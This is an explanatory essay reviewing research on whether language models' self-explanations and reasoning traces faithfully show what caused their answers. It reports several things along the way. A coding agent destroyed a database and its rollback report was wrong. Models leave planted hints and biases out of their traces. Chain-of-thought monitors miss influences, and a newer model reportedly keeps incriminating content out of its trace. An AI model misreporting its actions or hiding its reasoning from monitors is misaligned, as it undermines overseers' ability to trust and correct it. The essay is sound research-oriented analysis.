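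The list's length and harshness can make it look complete. Gizmodo's writer doubted that a chatbot involved in a major mistake could divide the blame accurately, and said that such a forceful confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. Most of the changes Crane demands don't depend on the confession. He wants confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens with limited permissions, and backups stored apart from the data. These measures would protect a database whether the agent guessed, misread a rule or ignored it.

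### Is it pointless to ask?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that replies of this kind aren't explanations in the usual technical sense. He correctly notes that generating one is just another run of the model, and concludes that this run composes a text to satisfy the question without examining how the first output came about. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the fact that the model predicts its reply one token at a time leaves open what information it uses to make the predictions.

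Sarkar's next premise is that a true explanation would refer to the training data, parameters or activations (intermediate values of the computation) involved in producing the output. This is a demanding standard. Sarkar himself observes that people rarely mention neurology when they explain their behaviour, and that their explanations still serve everyday purposes. It would be enough for the developer with the scrolling page to know whether the word "pagination" or something else in the specification led to the result.

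Sarkar argues that if the model can't draw on such information when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't possibly reflect it, "accurately or otherwise". But the stored vectors are activations, and they remain available while the context continues. That doesn't prove that a model can report on them, so the premise that it can't draw on such information is unproven rather than false. An explanation can also name the right cause without any access, just as an outsider reading the crow transcript might suspect that the example question was the cause.

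Sarkar's more modest conclusion still holds, that an explanation is an output like any other and has no special authority over the output it is about. His example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and were in legal databases, so their mistake was to check one output against another from the same source.

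In August 2025, the journalist Benj Edwards made a related argument in the Ars Technica article *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, using the Replit rollback as an example. He points out that a chatbot is often one component of a larger system and may have no information about the other components, and that a worried question encourages an answer that confirms the worry. Either could explain why Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. Both are good reasons to distrust an unchecked answer, but the agent's answer was easy to check, and it led Lemkin to the feature that recovered his data.

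Sarkar suggests that when a user asks why a system produced an output, the system should first state that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against the output. The user can weigh those arguments without believing that they caused the output. Someone trying to diagnose a misreading could similarly ask the model for a list of possible causes to test.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) defend a similar use in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Their position paper describes models' explanations of themselves as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable, meaning that they can help people make informed decisions and act effectively. Developers could use them for auditing and debugging. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they argue that the standard tests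 of faithfulness don't suit language models, whose outputs vary between runs and can change when a comma in the prompt does. This makes it hard for users to tell which explanations are safe to act on, and the paper reports no experiments of its own to show how they could.

The difficulty is smaller if the user tests the explanation first. Suppose the model says that the Pushkin example led it to answer with the breeding season. The user can remove the example and run the question several times. If the explanation was wrong, the user has lost a few minutes. Changing the standing instructions based on an untested explanation is riskier, since a wrong diagnosis leaves the real cause in place. At PocketOS, a developer who accepted "I guessed instead of verifying" as the diagnosis might add a rule against guessing, although the agent apparently already had one.

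## Do explanations given afterwards match what drove the answer?

The computation behind a model's answer is too complex to read directly, so researchers can't compare an explanation with the true cause and have to test its faithfulness indirectly. An explanation usually implies something about how the model would respond to a slightly different input, and researchers can try that input. Suppose a model says it answered the crow question with the breeding season because of the words "how long". Replacing those words should then change the answer. If it doesn't, the explanation was probably wrong.

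### Deleting words and asking for edits

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested explanations that can be checked in this way. They had a model classify a text, for example a film review as positive or negative, and then explain its answer. They asked it either to list the words it needed to classify the text, to black out those words itself, or to edit the text slightly to reverse the classification. A word list or redaction counted as faithful if the model answered "unknown" once the words were gone, and an edit counted as faithful if the answer flipped.

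In one example, the largest Llama 2 model rejected a candidate for a senior software engineering job. When the researchers asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it accept the candidate, the model replaced the biology degree on the CV with one in computer science. It then accepted the edited CV. The model has to judge the edited CV in a new conversation, because if it has just read a request for an acceptable CV, it may accept the result for that reason alone. The same precaution makes sense for a user testing a model's explanation of a misreading.

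Madsen and colleagues tested five models on four tasks and found no form of explanation that was reliable across all models and tasks. The largest Llama 2 model's edits were consistently faithful only for film reviews, and its word lists were consistently faithful only for two of the other tasks. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Rewording the request for an explanation made little difference to the largest Llama 2 model's results.

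These results cover only correct answers, because the researchers discarded every text that the model classified wrongly. But people mostly ask for an explanation after an error. The researchers also had to assume that the model read the request for an explanation correctly, which they say nobody can completely verify. A model that has misread its task may also misread that request.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar problem in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. When asked to pick out the decisive parts of a text, the models made selections that largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully reflect their own decisions. The researchers describe such a selection as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. The edits that the models proposed to change their answers didn't always do so either.

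Their remedy was to sample many different edits from the model, test each one, and keep those that worked, so the model only had to propose candidates. They also give a formula for estimating how many tries this takes. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard technique that estimates each word's influence by hiding parts of the input.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models for edits that would reverse their own answers, and the larger models' edits were substantially more likely to work. The researchers still recommend checking that the edits work. Even a successful edit shows only that the change was enough to reverse the answer. Rewriting the whole CV would have reversed it too, which is why researchers ask for the smallest edit possible.

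### Is this faithfulness or only consistency?

All of these tests check whether a model's outputs agree with each other. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the tests therefore measure self-consistency and can't establish faithfulness. A model might use one internal process to answer and another, with no shared parameters, to explain, and its outputs could still agree in every test. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

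They also compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks. In one test, researchers insert a few words into the input and call the explanation unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention those words. In another, they build a new input from the reasons in the explanation and check whether the answer stays the same. The tests gave widely different results for the same models and data, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property.

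The objection matters less to someone repairing a specification. If removing the part that the model's explanation identifies as the cause fixes the answer, the repair works even if the explanation doesn't describe what happened inside the model. The objection matters more when nobody can run that test, such as when a company wants to know whether a model will act on its stated reasons in a situation that hasn't come up yet. The only evidence then is that the model's behavior matched its stated reasons in the cases already tested, and its actual process might diverge from those reasons in the new case.

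Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that comes closer to the process. For each token $j$ of an input with $N$ tokens, they estimate $\phi_j$, the token's contribution to the model's output, and convert it to a share:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_i|}$$

CC-SHAP calculates these shares once for the answer and once for the explanation, averaging over the explanation's tokens, and compares the two. If the word "pagination" strongly affected the code an agent wrote but barely affected its explanation, the explanation probably drew on something else. Its authors call CC-SHAP a small step towards measuring faithfulness but still classify it as a measure of consistency.

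### Training explanations to draw on the same words

CC-SHAP takes more than four minutes per example, so Parcalabescu and Frank could use only about 100 examples per test. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used faster ways to estimate the influence of each word and built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank. It contains over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions by two small Llama models, with about five explanations for each answer. They used the bank to train models to give explanations that depend on the same input words as the answers.

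For each explanation, the researchers ranked the words of the question by their influence on the answer, ranked them again by their influence on the explanation, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $j$. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

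In one example, a model picked "windy" to answer a question about sails. Its best explanation was that wind fills sails, with a correlation of 0.25, while its worst focused on calm seas, with a correlation of 0.08. On a set of commonsense questions, the larger Llama model's average correlation was 0.18. Explanations of incorrect answers scored about as well on this measure as explanations of correct ones.

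The researchers trained the models on pairs of the best and worst of the five explanations, using direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text. The average on the commonsense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy changed little. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the average to 0.11.

Some of the percentages in the paper make the gains look larger than they are. It reports a 92.6% improvement for the worst explanations on a set of science questions, where the correlation went from −0.019 to 0.018, both practically zero. When the researchers repeated the training on a Qwen model, the figure for the worst explanations moved from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

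The result also depends on how one measures influence. The 0.18 comes from LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the effects. Layer integrated gradients gave 0.43 for the same model and questions. This method tracks how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. Training with one method brought little improvement when measured with the other. The two methods ranked the same explanation best out of five only about 20% of the time, which is what random choice would give. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. It's hard to say, then, that the training made the explanations more faithful in general.

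The measure also concerns the words that led the model to write the explanation, and these may differ from the reasons a reader finds in it. Three annotators rated the explanations almost equally plausible before and after training (2.92 and 2.88 out of 3). Admoni and colleagues leave open whether the trained explanations are more helpful to users.

### Predicting the next answer from the explanation

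In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) directly measure how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of what the model will do on related inputs, a property called *simulatability*.

Mayne and colleagues did this work partly because an older test had stopped working. Researchers used to plant a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentioned the cue's influence. In a summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 showed signs of reliably ignoring such cues and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue doesn't influence the answer, the explanation has no influence to mention, so the test can't show whether the model's explanations are faithful.

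The new questions came from seven public datasets. Six contain records, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The model had to decide, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would leave soon. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model had to choose which of two groups of people should die.

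The researchers paired each question with a similar one. For the records, this was another real record that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs. Using real records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers applied an earlier method to the cancer data, for example, it produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

Each of 18 models answered both questions in a pair and explained its answer to the first. Five language models then acted as predictors. Each predicted the second answer twice, once knowing only the first answer and once having also read the explanation. The researchers averaged the predictors' accuracy and calculated the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

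$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them. The gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means the predictors did better without them.

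All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The paper calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. The table covers the ten models for which the paper also gives the share of these explanations.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
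|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
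| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't consistently better. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but didn't help GPT-5.2. The models' stated confidence was more informative. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model claimed high confidence and by 4.5 points when it claimed low confidence, even though its low-confidence answers were correct more often. This pattern was clear in the GPT, Claude and Gemini models but not in the smaller open ones.

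Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes of answer. When a model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate predictor, improved less, from 17.2% to 11.8%. Recognizing that a small change won't matter is useful, but someone trying to fix an error needs to find a change that alters the answer.

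### Explanations by other models

Any reasonable explanation might help a predictor, even one unconnected to the model's own decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put the most weight on her tenure of less than three years, while Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the second record, she had a higher degree and a longer tenure. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right when they read that model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

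On average the difference was much smaller. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave an NSG of 35.9% and other models' explanations gave 31.7%, or roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. That advantage of about 4 points was the largest of any family, and the smallest was 1.7 points, for Gemma 3. Mayne and colleagues take the consistent advantage as evidence of privileged access. But any capable model that sees the question and the answer can provide most of what makes these explanations useful.

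### When the explanation misleads

In one Moral Machines case, four men are in a car and four women are crossing the road on a red signal. The car can continue into a barrier, killing the men, or swerve, killing the women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar justification for the first, and neither model mentioned gender.

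A reader who believed either explanation would have expected the same choice both times, but each model answered each version only once. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because it had to pick something, and an arbitrary choice here could have flipped by chance. Repeating both versions many times would show whether gender made the difference.

In another case, Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000 and cited her occupation as the main factor. It predicted that a black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical record did not. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so we can't tell from this pair which one mattered. Across the income questions, changes in race, sex or age didn't make highly misleading explanations more common, but changes in education or occupation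 did. The researchers suggest that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complex, relevant features, rather than hiding a bias.

An explanation counts as highly misleading in the table if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without it. The shares therefore include explanations that merely failed to help as well as ones that misled the predictors.

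Randomness in the models' answers accounts for less than half of the remaining error. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the 35.6% and 34.9% that the explanations achieved.

The NSG also varied widely between subjects. Over all models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on Moral Machines. All four Gemma 3 models had a negative NSG on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

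### How far the results apply to misread instructions

In all seven datasets, the model chose between two answers to a clear question. A developer whose agent built a scrolling page instead of separate pages faces a much wider range of possible outputs and causes. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure to free text remains an open problem. They did test the measure on multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, which don't come from tables. The NSG there was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main study.

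The pairs also varied the facts of a case but kept the instruction the same. Pay and length of service are obvious factors to mention when predicting whether an employee will leave, so a model can name the right one from general knowledge. The cause of a misreading may be much less obvious, as with the question about Pushkin that came before the one about crows. The study gives little reason to expect a model to name such a cause.

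The timing also differs. The models were told from the start to explain their answers, and the explanation came before or after the answer at random. An explanation written first can shape the answer, much as a reasoning trace can, so the results don't isolate explanations given afterwards.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They looked for unexpected responses to real user requests, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model had turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and when the researchers changed "hooked on" to "love", the story remained a comedy.

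The researchers trained two Qwen models on explanations of this kind and tested them on new cases. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific edits that often did not matter. Training a model to explain itself in this way may make its explanations sound more useful than they are. The cases were also harder than those of Mayne and colleagues, because the researchers had selected unexpected behaviour, and misreadings are usually unexpected too.

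The predictors in the study by Mayne and colleagues were language models, and the same explanation may be more or less useful to a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested human readers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. However, according to Madsen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that people considered models' explanations very convincing, but that how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model's behaviour.

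## Does the reasoning written before the answer show the misreading?

A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, unlike an explanation written afterward. If the model misread the task, the trace may contain the sentence where it restated the task incorrectly.

A trace can still mislead its reader, because the output may not depend on the reasoning in the trace, or may depend on something the trace leaves out.

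### Finding the sentence

The following example is invented. A shop owner asks a model for "customers who haven't ordered since March", meaning customers whose latest order was in March or earlier. The model returns a list that includes people who ordered in June. Its trace reads:

1. The user wants a list of names from the orders table.
2. So I need every customer with no order in March.
3. The table has a date column, so I can look for orders dated in March.
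4. I'll remove those customers and return everyone else.

The owner should read the trace from the start and compare each statement about the task with what they wanted. The misreading is in the second sentence. The model carries out that sentence correctly in the rest of the trace, so an owner who checked only the last steps would find nothing wrong.

Sometimes no sentence in the trace misstates the task. If the trace had repeated "customers who haven't ordered since March", the misreading would first have appeared in the plan to look for orders dated in March. So the owner also has to check the first step that makes sense under only one reading.

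*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on competition mathematics, its errors often emerged early and spread through steps that were consistent with each other. This gives some reason to read a trace from the beginning. In longer traces, it may be easier to work backwards. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a user who had a 97-step trace of a calculation and a tool that displayed the links between steps. She followed the links back from the wrong answer to a step where the model hadn't reduced the thousands digit when borrowing from it. Because this was an arithmetic error, rewording the question would probably not have prevented it.

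### Editing the trace and letting the model continue

To test whether the second sentence mattered, the owner can replace it with "So I need every customer whose latest order was in March or earlier", delete the later sentences because they repeat the error, and let the model continue. The owner should do this perhaps 20 times, and also let the model continue 20 times from the original sentence. If most of the edited runs give the right list and most of the others don't, changing the sentence was enough to change the output.

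The new sentence is also clearer than the original request, so the edit may work only because it adds information. A cleaner test is to cut the trace after the first sentence, let the model write many continuations, and compare those in which it reads the request correctly with those in which it doesn't. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks, so it recommends this kind of resampling. But if the model misreads the request every time, there are no correct continuations to compare, and the owner has to write one.

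Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model with 175 billion parameters by cutting its traces short or inserting mistakes. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The original trace multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model used that figure and got 6%, even though the question still contained the correct one. The options didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

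The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of these sets, the model got 96% right with or without a trace. A wrong sentence in a trace may therefore have no effect on the answer.

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the shop owner's test. The researchers inserted false restatements of a question's answer options into traces, for example by giving option A the label B, and let six open models continue. They counted a continuation as faithful if the model either corrected the false restatement and kept its original conclusion, or adopted it and changed its conclusion to match. On graduate-level science questions, the models' average faithfulness rates ranged from 46% to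 58%, so the conclusion often didn't fit the reasoning just before it.

The models were more responsive when the inserted text looked like a second thought. With relabelled options, QwQ responded to 69% of second thoughts and 40% of ordinary next steps. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook an ordinary step and continue their earlier reasoning. So if the owner's edit has no effect, that doesn't show the reading was irrelevant, because the model may have overlooked the edit.

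The final answer can also differ from what the trace concluded. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the trace's conclusion with a different one, QwQ's answer matched the new conclusion only about 20% of the time on the same science questions. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a model that misread a problem early in an unedited trace, corrected itself later in the trace and reached the right result, but then gave a wrong answer.

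### When the trace and the explanation disagree

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, edited models' reasoning traces to test how the models would later explain an output with a known cause. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without edits, each list included one expected item (Einstein, for the scientists) more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted into the trace a decision to leave that item out, with either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name) or a hostile one (he was human and the writer hated humans). Afterwards, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

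| Model | Reason inserted | Lists that still had the item | Explanations that gave the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hostile | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hostile | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In most explanations, the models gave some other reason, such as wanting to cover diverse fields. In one of the exceptions, the model described an instruction in its private "think" section, so it evidently still had the trace in its context. Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question even in runs where the item was still on the list, which would make disclosure look rarer than it was, especially for DeepSeek-R1. But this can't explain why Qwen3-8B rarely gave the inserted reason, because it nearly always dropped the item.

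In this experiment, a user who could read both texts would have done better to believe the trace. However, the inserted sentences were emphatic decisions about what to leave out, and an ordinary sentence that restates the task may influence the output less.

### Influences that traces leave out

Editing can test only what the trace contains, and an answer can depend on something the trace leaves out. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts, such as example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the traces didn't mention them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post, points out that this result refutes the view that the question affects the answer only through the trace. That view is naive because the model still has the whole specification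 when it writes the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025. According to Young, they inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer, so a long trace can't be assumed to be complete.

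Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, though a short answer may omit it along with most of the reasoning. The rates also depend on the scoring method. In an earlier comparison by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

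Hints that give away the answer are rare in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which a consistent model must answer yes to one and no to the other. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, arguing that comparing locations on different continents this way isn't meaningful.

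The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on 0.04%. These figures aren't comparable with the rates for hints, because they count only contradictions that meet both criteria. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the trace could be an accurate record of a poor process.

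*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a program that searches for unmentioned influences by proposing features that might matter, varying them in the input and testing whether the decisions change. Across three decision tasks and seven models, it found effects of gender and race that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as of language skills and the formality of the writing. The traces didn't mention these features as reasons.

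A passing remark can have a similar effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book. They then added a remark, such as that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. When the remark changed a model's choice, a second model that read the reasoning trace and knew which remark to look for detected its influence only 16% of the time. Detection was much better when the models wrote code and could choose the software library.

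Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested standing instructions that a developer might add to keep a model focused on relevant factors. These instructions cut detection on the everyday choices to as little as 5%, but the asides still changed the choices. A developer who adds such an instruction after a misreading and then checks only the trace could wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

### Does a hard task force the influence into the trace?

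Many of these influences are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that a trace is better understood as a scratchpad than as a narrative of the model's reasoning. If a model needs several written steps to use a piece of information, some of that work should appear in the trace.

METR tested whether the reasoning that a model writes before its answer (the trace) reveals its use of a clue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Each model received mathematics questions that it had failed ten times out of ten, together with a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to a brainteaser buried in an email. METR estimated how likely each model was to work out a clue without writing a trace, and found 21,272 runs with clues that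 the model couldn't use that way. Only three of these runs had a trace that plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue. Across all the clues, including easy ones, an automatic detector that read the traces recognized 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue.

This standard is looser than the one in Chen's study. In METR's example, a model writes in its trace that the numbers in a clue came from a dream, then does the calculation correctly. METR counts the trace as faithful under the looser standard because it includes the calculation steps. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. A trace that meets the looser standard would usually be enough for the shop owner to find the wrong step, but it wouldn't show what in the specification led to that step.

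Duzan and Cooper Stickland found partial support for METR's argument. They split the fact behind an aside into a chain of linked facts, so a model had to connect, for example, an airline to its operator, the operator to a contractor, and the contractor to a fine for withholding pay. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, but about half of the influences still went undetected.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that a task can require a trace even though a particular influence on the answer doesn't. One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid conditions from descriptions of patients. They sampled many traces with a given detail in the prompt and many without it, and calculated

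$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

where $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the rates of correct diagnosis. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Then $R$ is 0.2, meaning that the patient's sex contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers. A complete trace would give it as a factor at least that often.

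The researchers used only cases where Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a reasoning trace, to make sure the trace was necessary. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field that recorded a query about thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason.

The researchers then checked whether these details affected the answer directly or through the trace. They took traces written without the detail, stopped each one once the model had settled on an answer, added the detail to the prompt and asked for the answer immediately. The detail had only about 7% (sex) or 14% (thyroxine) of its usual effect. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the trace, even though the trace doesn't mention the detail. *Thought Branches* reports a similar result for hints, which influenced the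 trace in a subtle, cumulative way that persisted after the hint was removed.

These results are compatible with METR's. The models METR tested had to work through the clue itself, whereas a patient's sex can slightly affect many steps that are about something else. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that an influence becomes visible when the model must devote enough consecutive steps to it. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters, so results for larger models may differ.

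Even on a hard question, a single sentence of the reasoning may not matter. Xiong and colleagues found that most models were less faithful to inserted steps on harder questions. They suggest that complex reasoning may depend less on individual steps. A model may need its trace as a whole but still reach the same answer after someone changes one sentence.

A trace is therefore more likely to show which reading the model acted on than why it adopted that reading. A coding agent planning a scrolling page will probably write about loading items as the visitor scrolls, and the developer can recognize the misreading there. But the earlier question about Pushkin could affect the trace for the question about crows in the way the patient's sex did. The trace might go straight to the breeding season without mentioning Pushkin.

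### Current models and summarised traces

Traces may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says the model has lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its trace is less able to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found Astra better able to control what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's technical documentation calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

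OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. However, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage from the documentation that reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations and lists results both with and without pressure to evade. The decrease may therefore extend to ordinary use. Its effect on misreadings is less clear. An innocent misstatement of the task isn't incriminating, so a model could still write down how it understood the request even as its cheating became harder to catch.

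Many users can't read that sentence. Duzan and Cooper Stickland note that Anthropic's interface returned only a summary of the trace for the Claude 4.5 models, so their detection rates for those models reflect what was visible in the summary. With later Claude models, developers have to request even the summary. An accurate summary can still shorten "So I need every customer with no order in March" to a remark about filtering customers by date, which fits both readings. The shop owner also can't edit the original trace and let the model continue from it. If the summary contains a wrong restatement, the owner can reword the request and see whether the error goes away, but the full trace may contain a wrong restatement that the summary omits.

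## Does a model know things about its own decisions that an observer cannot?

A developer whose coding agent mistakenly built a scrolling page could ask the agent why, or give the full transcript to a different model and ask that one. If the agent can draw only on the transcript, its account of the error is no better than the other model's informed guess. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, models' own explanations were only slightly more useful than those written by other models, so the agent's advantage may be small.

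Any advantage a model has over an observer would have to come from *privileged access*, meaning information about its own processing that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. The agent's stored vectors could provide this information, but only if its answer depends on them.

### What counts as privileged access

Researchers set different standards for whether a model knows something about itself that an observer cannot. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, require a model to report a fact about itself that a stronger model can't report, even when the stronger model is given the first model's training data and the same question. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the model to learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of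 computation or less. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer.

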